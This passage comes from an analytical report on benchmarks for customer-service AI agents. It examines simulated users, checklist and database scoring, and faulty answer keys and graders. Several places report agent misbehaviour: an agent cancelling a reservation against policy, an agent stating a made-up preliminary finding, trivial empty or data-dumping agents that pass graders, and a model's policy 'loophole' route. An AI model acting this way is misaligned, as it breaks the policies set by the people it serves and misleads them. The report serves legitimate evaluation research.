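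This is a problem for benchmarks that rely on a free prompt, such as VoiceAgentEval, although its calls don't depend on a trap at the end and may tolerate more wandering. VoiceAgentEval's conditions for when the simulated customer cooperates or hangs up already read like rules, so a program could apply at least some of them, for example by counting dodged questions.

The way a user delivers the facts also affects the score. On 200 cases, Chen and colleagues replaced BRIDGE with fixed templates that presented the prescribed information. Models passed 43.5% of the time with the templates, compared with 36.5% with BRIDGE. Chen and colleagues think the templates made the test easier because they stated every fact explicitly, whereas a model playing the user rephrases facts and sometimes omits them.

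The coding benchmark *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) uses a lighter form of control. The user's opening message is fixed, and the simulator checks a draft of every later reply before sending it. If the user claims in a draft to have run code, for instance, the simulator rewrites it, because the simulated user cannot run code.

All of this measures whether the simulated user follows the scenario. It could do so perfectly and still not behave like a real customer. Three annotators rated 40 BRIDGE conversations for naturalness and gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5, but they didn't rate any human conversations for comparison.

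### Sounding human

Xu and colleagues compared their simulated dialogues with human ones in three tests. Rated from 0 to 9 on how human they seemed, the simulated dialogues scored 8.27 and the human ones 8.50. When judges labeled each dialogue as human or AI, they called all 150 human dialogues and 149 of the 150 simulated ones human. In side-by-side comparisons, the simulated dialogue won 86 of 150 pairs and the human one won 64.

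The judges labelled 299 of 300 dialogues human, which is weaker evidence than it looks because a judge who called everything human would get almost the same result. The test included no obviously artificial dialogues, so it can't show whether the judges could spot one. Xu and colleagues say they used both people and a language model as judges, but not which produced these figures.

They also don't define a win in the side-by-side test. If the winner was the dialogue that seemed more human, judges picked the simulated customers more often than the real ones. If the winner was the dialogue that seemed more likely to be AI, judges identified the simulated one slightly more often than chance. Random guessing would give a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time, so the result is weak evidence under either reading.

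Even if simulated customers are indistinguishable from people, agents may not succeed equally often with both. Imagine two customers with the same complaint. One gives his card number, the date and the amount in his first message. The other says "it's about that charge", and the agent has to ask three questions to get the same details. A judge would accept both as human, but only the second customer tests whether the agent asks the right questions. If the simulator produces mostly customers like the first, the success rate can come out too high even though each dialogue passes as human.

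### Putting people in the simulator's place

A better test keeps the agent and the tasks fixed and replaces the simulated user with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues published one in *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026). They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), 18 in all. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks, while GPT-4o remained the agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

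The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with US participants. With simulated users it had succeeded in 50.0%, since the 18 tasks were spread evenly over the six levels. Those averages are fairly close, but they hide larger differences that cancel out. To measure these, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a statistic called expected calibration error:

E = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the success rate with simulated users at that level, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of 0 means the two rates are equal at every level.

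For example, on tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Weighted equally, the two levels have close averages, 30% for simulated users and 34.9% for participants, but the calibration error, which averages the absolute gap at each level, is 25.9 points. Over all six levels, the error was 15.1 points for US participants.

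Some of that error probably comes from chance rather than from the simulation. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five on average will still fail five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 0% level therefore includes some tasks that the agent can sometimes complete, and it would also have had some successes there in a rerun with the same simulated user. Seshadri and colleagues don't report how large the error would be for such a rerun.

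Luck is a poor explanation for the differences between groups of people, however, because every group had the same tasks and the same simulated results. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the figures were:

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

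Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. The gap in success remained after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

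The agent serves some customers worse than others, and a benchmark with one kind of simulated customer can't detect this difference. VoiceAgentEval's five personality types don't help much in detecting the dialect gap, because they vary in patience and decisiveness rather than in how they speak.

Seshadri and colleagues also changed the model that played the customer and ran all 115 retail tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This spread of nearly nine points is larger than many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Scores varied least over three runs when GPT-4o played both roles, and the team suggests that closely matched agent and user models may make results more stable. Three runs are too few to establish that, but the possibility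 is one more reason to repeat VoiceAgentEval with a customer other than GPT-4.1.

Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 100 scenarios and found that replacing the model behind BRIDGE changed each agent's pass rate by at most 4%. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and models were different, but one would expect this result if fixed rules make most of the simulated user's decisions.

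### Easier than people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) reports a broader human study. It covered all 165 τ-bench tasks, with 451 people in the United States and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the team could also measure how much people differ from one another. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks.

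The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". It did worse than with people when the user was played by one of four models that their makers had fine-tuned to imitate people or play users. The team attributes this to these models' trouble following complex instructions, which would also make them poor substitutes for real customers.

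One retail task shows how the easy mode works. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to try again after an authentication error, and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. GPT-4o needed three turns, compared with eight for the person.

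Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People used a polite expression in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. When something went wrong, real customers complained more directly, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, the user alone was at fault, for instance by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A company that studied only simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might miss that the agent needs to cope better with confused customers. Some of the human errors may come from the experiment, though, because a paid participant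 acting out a return has less reason to get the details right than a customer who wants their money back.

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores: conversational style, how the user reveals information, clarification, reactions to errors, calibration, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

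The separate scores are more informative than the index. The calibration error between one group of people and another was 8.1 points, which is roughly the lowest error to expect from a simulator. GPT-4o came close at 9.6, even though its style score was only 31.5, compared with 87.4 for people. GPT-5.1 had a better style score (47.3) and a better index, but its calibration error was 17.2. So a simulator that talks more like a customer can still give less accurate success rates.

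Both human studies concern retail and airline service. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (May 2026), Liu, Yun and colleagues used a framework called realsim to study a wider range of conversations. They collected about 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains, from nutrition to job applications, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. They then compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions, including the user's intent, feedback, emotions, knowledge and errors.

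Simulated users again gave far more praise than real users, revealed more about themselves and mostly wrote more. The exception was UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages. It came closest to people on most dimensions, but some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data, which probably helped.

The realsim study compares whole distributions, so it can catch problems that a dialogue-by-dialogue Turing test would miss, such as nearly all of a thousand simulated users being pleased. The study also found that the differences between real and simulated users vary by domain. Real job applicants mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini's simulated applicants asked for advice on how to do it. One simulator might therefore be realistic in some of VoiceAgentEval's six domains and not in others. However, realsim doesn't measure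 whether the assistant succeeded, so it can't show how much any of these differences would change a score.

### Whether better personas help

Telling the simulator to act more like a person can make the measured success rates less accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share of messages with a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. VoiceAgentEval's personas contain many of the same instructions, which could also have made its success rates less accurate.

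Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. When they gave the simulated user a typical local name and a home city, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, hardly changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans. Asking it to be less polite improved results for speakers of African American Vernacular English but worsened them for speakers of Standard American English.

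In realsim, more detailed personas made simulated users write more. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to be a human user, and 2,102 when given a persona made for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The model apparently treated the persona's details as things to mention.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, October 2026) took a more systematic approach. Its system, CUE, learns from the difference between what real users wrote and what simulators would have written at the same point. It turns a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's behaviour, then turns the numbers into written instructions for whichever model plays the customer. It can also create new customers by generating new lists of numbers.

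They tested CUE on 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between that figure and the success rate with newly generated users, for three models playing the customer. RealUserSim is an earlier method that extracts detailed personas from real conversations.

| Simulated user | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
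|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| RealUserSim | 35 | 5 | 31 |
| CUE | 32 | 10 | 12 |

CUE clearly helped with Gemini, made almost no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini and made results worse with Llama. The plain simulator with no persona did surprisingly well, although a judge could nearly always tell it from a person. PPol, a method that develops personas to be realistic, shows even more clearly that a simulator can sound human without producing the results a human would. With Gemini, it made the simulated user much harder to tell from a human, but the error in the success rate rose from 21 points to 34.

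Kantharuban and Mueller also tested whether a simulator could reproduce individual outcomes. They built a persona from a person's finished conversation, had it attempt the same task, and checked whether the agent got the same result, success or failure, as it had with that person. CUE's best score was 0.62 on a measure where guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. The plain simulator scored 0.56 with the same model. Perfect agreement is unrealistic because the same person might succeed one day and fail the next, but these scores are too low to support claims about particular customers.

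### Which comparisons simulation protects

The main argument for simulated users is that testing with people is so expensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of simulating the 5,880 conversations in their original comparison (490 for each of 12 models) at about $300, not counting the judges or the running of two small models on their own machines. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 people for about 500 conversations with one agent. A team that wanted human results for 12 agents would have to do that 12 times, which is impractical to repeat after every change to a prompt.

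Simulation is also easier to repeat, as long as the simulator stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but its maker had retired it. King and Flanigan avoid this problem by releasing an open-weight model as their simulated user. Xu and colleagues say they could upgrade the model behind VoiceAgentEval's customers, but if changing the simulator can move scores by nine points, results from before and after the upgrade wouldn't be comparable.

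Finally, every agent meets the same set of customers. With human participants, one agent might happen to get the more patient people. To see how far this advantage goes, write an agent's score with simulated users as its score with people plus a bias b. The measured difference between agents A and B is then:

simulated difference = human difference + (b_A − b_B)

If the simulator inflates both agents' scores equally, the biases cancel and the comparison is sound. This is plausible for two versions of one agent that differ only in, for example, how they look up an order. It's less plausible when the agents differ in how they deal with people. Suppose A is good at drawing out missing details and B is not. A simulated customer who volunteers everything hides B's weakness, so b_B is larger than b_A and the benchmark understates A's lead. It would also understate an advantage in calming angry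 customers if the simulated ones seldom get angry.

None of the human studies tested whether the biases cancel. Seshadri and colleagues used one agent, and so did Zhou and colleagues in their human conversations, which Kantharuban and Mueller reused. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the agent, and the five simulators they tried kept roughly the same order, but no people talked to that agent. Kantharuban and Mueller list the ranking of agents as an open question. For now, a large gap between two agents is probably real, but a gap of a point or two could come from the choice of simulated customer. The top two models on TurnFlow are less than one point apart, as are doubao-1.5-32k and GPT-4.1 on VoiceAgentEval when its scores are converted to a 100-point scale.

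A score of 78% with simulated customers doesn't mean that 78% of real customers would get what they came for, and it is even less informative about a particular group of customers. Simulated conversations are more reliable for finding faults. If an agent doesn't ask Zhang Qiang for his ID digits, it has skipped a step, whether the customer is simulated or real. Finding no faults is weaker evidence that the agent works, because the simulated customer may never have created the situations that cause them.

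As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents broadly with simulators, then have people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases, and report whether the agents still rank in the same order. Using several simulators is cheaper but can't replace the human check, because most of the general-purpose models Zhou and colleagues tested were too easy on the agent in the same way. VoiceAgentEval needs a human check even more. The customers in the human studies have a request and want the agent's help, whereas the people VoiceAgentEval's agents call often didn't ask for the conversation and may only want to end it.

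## Scoring whether the task was carried out

VoiceAgentEval scores whether an agent completed its task by checking the call transcript against a list of the steps in the procedure. τ-bench relies mainly on what the agent changed in the database. The two methods can score the same conversation differently because a transcript and a database record different information.

### From a procedure to a checklist

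The bank's instructions for Zhang Qiang's call are a page of sample lines, advice and timings, which a grader can't mark directly. Xu and colleagues therefore have a language model turn each procedure into a checklist:

1. The model splits the text into workflow nodes, which are single checkable steps.
2. It rewrites each node as a criterion in plain language. In the bank call, one might be that the agent asked for the last four digits of the ID card.
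3. It compares the criteria with the original procedure to find missing steps, and with one another to find overlaps. If there are too many of either, an automatic repair revises the list.
4. It gives each criterion its prerequisites, meaning the nodes that have to come earlier.

Omitting a required step from the scoring, or counting one twice, distorts the score. An agent loses no points for skipping the omitted step and loses double for skipping the repeated one.

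Experts in each business area then check the list for missing steps and for prerequisites in the wrong order, and correct any errors by hand. Xu and colleagues report that the automatic split was more than 95% consistent with the experts' judgment, though they don't say what they counted as consistent.

After each call, an LLM judge (a language model that scores text against written criteria) reads the whole dialogue and marks the checklist. The marks give three numbers between 0 and 1:

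- K is the share of key nodes that the agent completed. Key nodes are the steps that decide whether the call succeeds.
- A is the share of all nodes that it completed, including branches for unusual calls.
- P is the process score, which measures whether the steps came in the right order.

The task-flow compliance score combines them in two stages:

Coverage = 0.7K + 0.3A

TFC = 0.7 × Coverage + 0.3P

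Substituting the first formula into the second gives TFC = 0.49K + 0.21A + 0.30P. The key nodes' total weight is more than 0.49, since they also count towards A. Xu and colleagues argue that reaching the business goal matters more in an outbound call than keeping strictly to the order. They say they chose the weights by comparing automatic scores with experts' scores, but they give no results for other weights and no formula for P.

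The 12 models they tested had TFC scores between 0.71, for Kimi-K2, and 0.83, for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Scoring the bank call

Xu and colleagues publish the bank call without its checklist or score, so the marks below only illustrate how the formulas work. Each of the eight steps is one node, and a step counts as done if the agent carried out the main part of it. The key nodes are steps 3, 5 and 6, because the bank can't settle the complaint without the details, a plan, and the customer's agreement and proof of identity. The process score is the share of completed steps whose prerequisites the agent had already completed.

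| Step | Key node | Done | In order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and opening | | Yes | Yes |
| 2. First trust | | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Collecting details | Key | Yes, but the agent asked only about the time and the card | Yes |
| 4. Preliminary judgment | | Yes, in turn 16 | Yes |
| 5. Solution | Key | Yes, but without the offer to freeze the deduction | No, the three-day plan came in turn 12, before step 4 |
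| 6. Confirmation with identity check | Key | No | |
| 7. Follow-up | | Yes, but without the phone number | No, step 6 never happened |
| 8. Closing | | No | |

The agent completed two of the three key nodes and six of the eight nodes overall, and four of those six came in order:

Coverage = 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 6/8 ≈ 0.69

TFC = 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 4/6 ≈ 0.68

This score depends heavily on which steps someone chose as key nodes before the call. If step 4 were a key node and step 6 were not, the same call would score 0.85. The 0.16 difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. However, every model is scored on the same key nodes, so a different choice wouldn't necessarily change their order.

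The size of the nodes also affects the score. If a step counted only when the agent had done every part of it, steps 3, 5 and 7 would fail and Coverage would drop from 0.69 to 0.11. Splitting step 3 into separate nodes for the date, the card, the transaction and the harm done would make the drop smaller, which is a good reason to make nodes small.

A larger problem is that following the procedure doesn't achieve the goal. If the agent had asked whether Zhang was satisfied with the plan and checked his identity at the right moment, its TFC would have risen to 0.93. If it had carried out all eight steps in order, it would have scored 1. Zhang would still not know why the bank took his 200 yuan, although the scenario's objective includes clarifying the reason. Step 4 requires only a guess, and the script has a blank where the type of fee should go. The agent has no account records to check,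 and the real investigation comes after the call.

The agent tells Zhang that its initial findings point to an automatic deduction, but it has investigated nothing. Step 4 of the checklist still counts as complete because the agent has offered a preliminary judgment. VoiceAgentEval penalises invented facts under interaction quality, so the task score alone can overstate how well the agent handled the call.

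A bank may still want this score, because it needs to know whether the agent follows procedures that exist for good reasons, such as checking identity before acting on an account. But a high TFC shows only that the agent followed the script. To learn whether the script settles complaints, the bank would have to look at what happens to real customers.

### Branches and steps that don't apply

A fixed checklist suits calls that go as planned, but in an unusual call some steps no longer make sense, and the grader must not penalize the agent for skipping them. VoiceAgentEval's checklists contain branch nodes for such calls, but Xu and colleagues don't explain how they score a branch that the call never reaches.

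*INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) sets out explicit rules for scoring whether an agent carried out its task. In the dataset's calls, an AI agent phones an American health insurer to check whether a patient's plan pays for certain drugs. The agent has to identify the patient, ask whether the plan is active, and ask about each drug. If the insurer can't find the patient's record, all the questions about coverage and drugs become "not applicable", and the grader leaves them out.

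This rule affects a large share of real calls. Of the 50 calls in the dataset, the insurer found the record in only 23 and confirmed active coverage in 14. A plain completion rate would give the other calls low scores even if the agent had handled them perfectly.

Kulkarni and colleagues also give most steps two marks, one for whether the required information came up in the call and one for whether the right person asked for it before the other person gave it. If the insurer's representative mentions that the plan is active before the agent asks, the step passes on information but fails on procedure.

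The bank could use the same distinction. If Zhang volunteers his card number, the agent is right not to ask for it. But the agent must still follow the identity check procedure, because its purpose is to make callers prove who they are. The bank can't use a single "done" mark to record both whether the agent has the information it needs and whether it followed the required procedure.

Branching procedures are also hard for the agents. In 2024, FlowBench tested agents on following written workflows. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has harder cases built from Meituan's business data, with 397 tasks in 23 scenarios. Some procedures are wide, with about 58 possible end points on average but at most three levels of choices, while others are deep, with long chains of conditions. By this report's definition, SOP-Maze is a single-turn test, since the model gets the procedure and an input,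 often a finished conversation, in one prompt.

Wang and colleagues graded free-form replies without an LLM judge. They numbered the reference replies in the procedure and required the model to include the number of the reply it was using with its own wording. A program then compared the number with the answer key. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.2, and anything else earned 0.

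The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, scored 46 out of 100. It did much better on deep procedures (64) than on wide ones (32). Models often took the wrong branch or skipped steps because they wrongly treated the conditions for a later step as already met. They also failed to notice when customers changed their minds. In one conversation, a customer threatens to file a complaint and later decides not to, but models still reported a complaint.

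These models are now old, but their scores show how partial credit can mislead. DeepSeek scored 46 but got only 132 of the 397 tasks right, about a third. In the scenario about detecting risky content, no model scored above 20, the score for answering every question wrongly in the correct format.

### Comparing databases

τ-bench avoids checklists. Each task comes with the correct changes to the database, and a program compares the final database with the one those changes would produce. Yao and colleagues write the score for one conversation as

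r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Because each factor is either 0 or 1, the agent has to get both right, and there is no partial credit.

In the task about Mei Davis's return, the second check searches the text of the agent's messages for the two sums she asked about, "54.04" and "41.64". The search is fast and always gives the same result for the same messages, while an LLM judge's verdict may vary.

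This method catches failures that a reader of the transcript can miss. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer their flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. An agent can also make a change it shouldn't. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a τ²-bench customer who asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. An LLM judge that read the transcript passed the agent, while the database comparison failed it.

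Im ran 2,160 conversations in the airline and retail domains. In 11.1% of all conversations without extra safeguards, the agent changed the database when the task called for no change. Nearly all of these cases came from the airline domain, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% in retail. Airline policies forbid more of what customers ask for, so the agent has more opportunities to grant a request it should refuse.

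VoiceAgentEval's checklist would be poorly suited to these cases because it measures which steps the agent completed, and so mostly lists things to do. An agent that completes every step and then does something forbidden loses no points unless the checklist includes a node for that action.

### What the final database can't show

An agent can break the policy and still leave the database in the correct state. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, even though the policy requires it. The database looks the same either way. Im cites a 2026 study of the τ²-bench airline domain by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

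If the bank in Zhang's case had a database, an agent could refund the 200 yuan without checking who was on the phone and still pass. The money would go to the right account this time, but the same agent might later refund someone pretending to be the customer. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that scoring outcomes alone can hide skipped critical steps and invented tool use. A checklist would catch the missing identity check, because checking identity is one of the nodes.

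An agent can also pass tasks without doing anything. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 6.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 38% of its airline tasks, more than the roughly 35% of airline tasks that the original GPT-4o agent had passed.

An agent that ignores the customer can pass many airline tasks, because the customer asks for something the policy forbids and the right outcome is an unchanged database. The grader can't distinguish a polite, well-explained refusal from silence. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that printed all the data it could find. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the grader searches the output for the required information and the right number appeared somewhere in it.

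The empty agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, so another agent that passes 25 may have passed those same 19 and only 6 of the 31 tasks that need some action or information. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the scores of such trivial agents, which would at least give readers a baseline. VoiceAgentEval's checklist doesn't have this weakness, because an agent that says nothing completes no steps.

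Finally, some goals leave no record in a database. Several of VoiceAgentEval's sub-scenarios could end in a record that a program could check, such as a repair booking, an interview time or an updated address, but a birthday greeting or an attempt to restore trust does not. In a sales call, a program could check whether the simulated customer booked a gym visit. That booking wouldn't show that a real person would have agreed, because it depends on the conditions in the customer's persona and on how easily the model playing the customer is persuaded.

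### Right answers that the key rejects

An end-state check can fail an agent that reaches an acceptable outcome if the answer key omits that outcome. In one τ²-bench airline task, a customer wants to change flights on a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the correct outcome in the answer key is a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the benchmark failed the model for upgrading the customer to another cabin and then changing the flights. The policy allows both steps, since basic economy passengers can change cabin and passengers in other cabins can change flights.

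In that announcement, Anthropic called the solution legitimate and presented it as creative problem solving. But in the model's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic described both this route and the related one of cancelling the booking and making a new one, instead of modifying it, as loopholes that kept to the letter of the policy. The basic economy example in Yao and colleagues' original paper, however, treats cancelling and rebooking as the right solution.

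The agent had only the written policy, which allowed both steps. The airline may well have meant basic economy tickets to be hard to change, but a key that rejects the combination tests the agent on a rule it wasn't given. The better fix is to change the policy text or accept both outcomes. A checklist wouldn't have avoided the problem, since it would probably have had a node for refusing the change.

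Many keys are wrong in simpler ways. Princeton researchers publish a cleaned version of the airline tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the original 50. They removed tasks whose keys contained the wrong passenger details, contained the wrong type of value, or broke the benchmark's own policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the agent isn't allowed to cancel. They also removed tasks that were ambiguous or asked for changes that were impossible because the dates had passed.

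Yao and colleagues used repeated runs to look for ambiguities in the retail tasks, but these runs don't catch every fault of this kind. They mainly reveal tasks on which agents often fail or get different results. If the key contains the same mistake that agents tend to make, such as cancelling a flight against the policy, the runs will match the key and the task will look fine.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of airline runs and found that task errors had lowered by nearly 50% the share of tasks that leading agents completed in all five attempts. A careful agent fails a task with a wrong answer key every time, so such errors lower its score most when a task counts only if the agent completes it repeatedly.

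In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which corrects many of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Some of the fixes came from an audit by Amazon, and others from users of the benchmark, including Anthropic. The fixes correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading. Scores from before and after the fixes aren't directly comparable, because they were graded against different answer keys.

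### Errors in the scoring program

The program that applies the answer key can be wrong too. Xiao and Cai audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases, in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (November 2026). They listed errors and, where they could, regraded the models' original answers with a corrected key or program.

In one benchmark, models calculate a person's income tax. The scoring program deleted the decimal point from answers, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. For each of three models, it marked 8 or 9 of the 96 answers correct, while a corrected program marked between 87 and 91 of the same answers correct. In a different tax benchmark, the program that produced the answer key left out an instruction to enter zero when a subtotal was negative. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key and reduced the gap between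 two of the models from 14 questions to 4.

Two other cases come closer to customer service:

- In an office task, the agent has to tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budget covers it. The grader only searches for the totals. When Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals and all three budget judgments reversed, the replies earned full marks.
- In the banking tasks of the τ family, an earlier version of the grader could fail an agent for making one extra, harmless lookup, because the log of lookups was part of the database it compared. Sierra has since fixed this.

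The budget task resembles Mei Davis's task, where the grader also searches for two numbers. An agent could swap the two sums, telling her that the return saves what the exchange would save, and the text search would still succeed.

Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks that they could inspect and cases that looked suspicious, so their audit can't show how common such errors are overall. They also wrote the budget replies themselves, so the replies prove that the grader can be fooled but not that agents often fool it.

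Errors can also come from the software that connects an agent to the benchmark. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two different scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass its messages on. One scaffold, the Generalist, trailed the other by 13 points on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Much of the gap arose because τ-bench computes a score only when the conversation formally ends, and the Generalist often closed its conversations in a way that didn't trigger scoring. Only about half of its runs received a grade, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures, which made the Generalist look worse at customer service than it was.

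Proper corrections can also change rankings. The same paper describes an announced regrading of τ²-bench results that moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Zhu and colleagues give a formula for how much wrong keys might matter. If p is the measured success rate and each verdict has a chance e of being wrong, the expected true rate is

μ = e + (1 − 2e)p

In BIRD, a test of writing database queries, about 11.65% of the sampled answer keys were wrong. Correcting for these errors lowers the leading system's accuracy from 74.9% to about 69%. When chance is also taken into account, its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. The correction also multiplies the differences between systems by (1 − 2e), where e is the share of wrong verdicts. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, a measured gap of 10 points corresponds to an expected true gap of 8.

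The formula assumes that errors affect every system alike, which is doubtful for customer-service agents. If a key wrongly lists a cancellation as the correct outcome, an agent that gives in to the customer passes and one that follows the policy fails. Such errors can favour one agent over another, and no general correction will remove the bias. Someone has to read the tasks, and ideally the conversations too. Anthropic suggests starting with tasks that a strong model fails in every one of many attempts, because these are more likely to be broken than beyond the model's ability.

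### Partial credit or all or nothing

VoiceAgentEval, unlike τ-bench, gives partial credit, which is more informative for someone trying to improve an agent. The 0.68 score for the bank call and its checklist show that the agent handled the opening well but skipped the identity check. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the call would score 0, the same as a call in which the agent did nothing right.

Averaging partial scores can give the same result to agents that differ greatly in usefulness. With the key nodes chosen above, an agent that always skips step 6, the identity check, but otherwise follows the bank's procedure perfectly scores 0.77 on every call. An agent that handles 77% of its calls perfectly and scores 0 on the rest has the same average. The bank couldn't use the first agent at all, but it could use the second under supervision if someone caught the failed calls. An all-or-nothing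 rule would give the first agent 0% and the second 77%.

VoiceAgentEval's published TFC scores are averages across calls. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.83, which could mean that it made a small omission in nearly every call, or that it handled most calls perfectly and failed badly in a few. The average doesn't show which happened, though the marks for each call could.

All-or-nothing scoring has drawbacks. A single error in the answer key can turn a good run into a complete failure, whereas a faulty entry in a long checklist lowers the score by only a few points. It also distinguishes poorly between weak agents, which may all score near 0 even if one gets much further than another. And it treats every required detail as equally serious, so an agent that processes Mei Davis's return correctly but leaves out one of the two sums fails just as completely as an agent that returns the wrong item.

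Anthropic lists a third option, a hybrid in which the agent must pass some checks and can earn partial credit on others. This suits business procedures, where steps differ in importance. The bank could make the identity check compulsory and give partial credit for the rest. Where a call leaves a record, the bank could also check the database for changes the policy forbids, so that completing the other steps couldn't make up for them. Zhang's call would then fail because of the missing identity check, and the developer would still have the 0.68 and the marks that produced it.

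## Scoring the quality of the conversation

VoiceAgentEval's second score, General Interaction Capability (GIC), is meant to detect when an agent follows a procedure closely but still exhausts the customer.

### Eight marks for each reply

A language model gives every reply from the agent 0, 1 or 2 points on each of eight dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
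| Naturalness | 0.20 | Colloquial, concise speech that suits the agent's role |
| Coherence | 0.20 | A reply that follows from the conversation |
| Hallucination handling | 0.20 | Nothing beyond what the agent's instructions contain |
| Redundancy | 0.10 | No padding, and not too many questions at once |
| Emotional richness | 0.10 | A fitting response when the customer is upset |
| Intent understanding | 0.10 | A grasp of what a vague or sarcastic customer means |
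| Noise resistance | 0.06 | Staying on course when the customer is incoherent |
| Safety issues | 0.04 | A steady response to abuse or to questions about company secrets |

Xu and colleagues drew up this list by breaking down the abilities a model ought to have in theory, and by going through bad calls from real deployments to see which problems kept recurring. Each dimension has written criteria for each mark. In short form, three of them are:

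| Dimension | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Irrelevant, confused, or repeats the same polite phrases | Relevant, but courtesy gets in the way of the task | Follows smoothly and advances the task |
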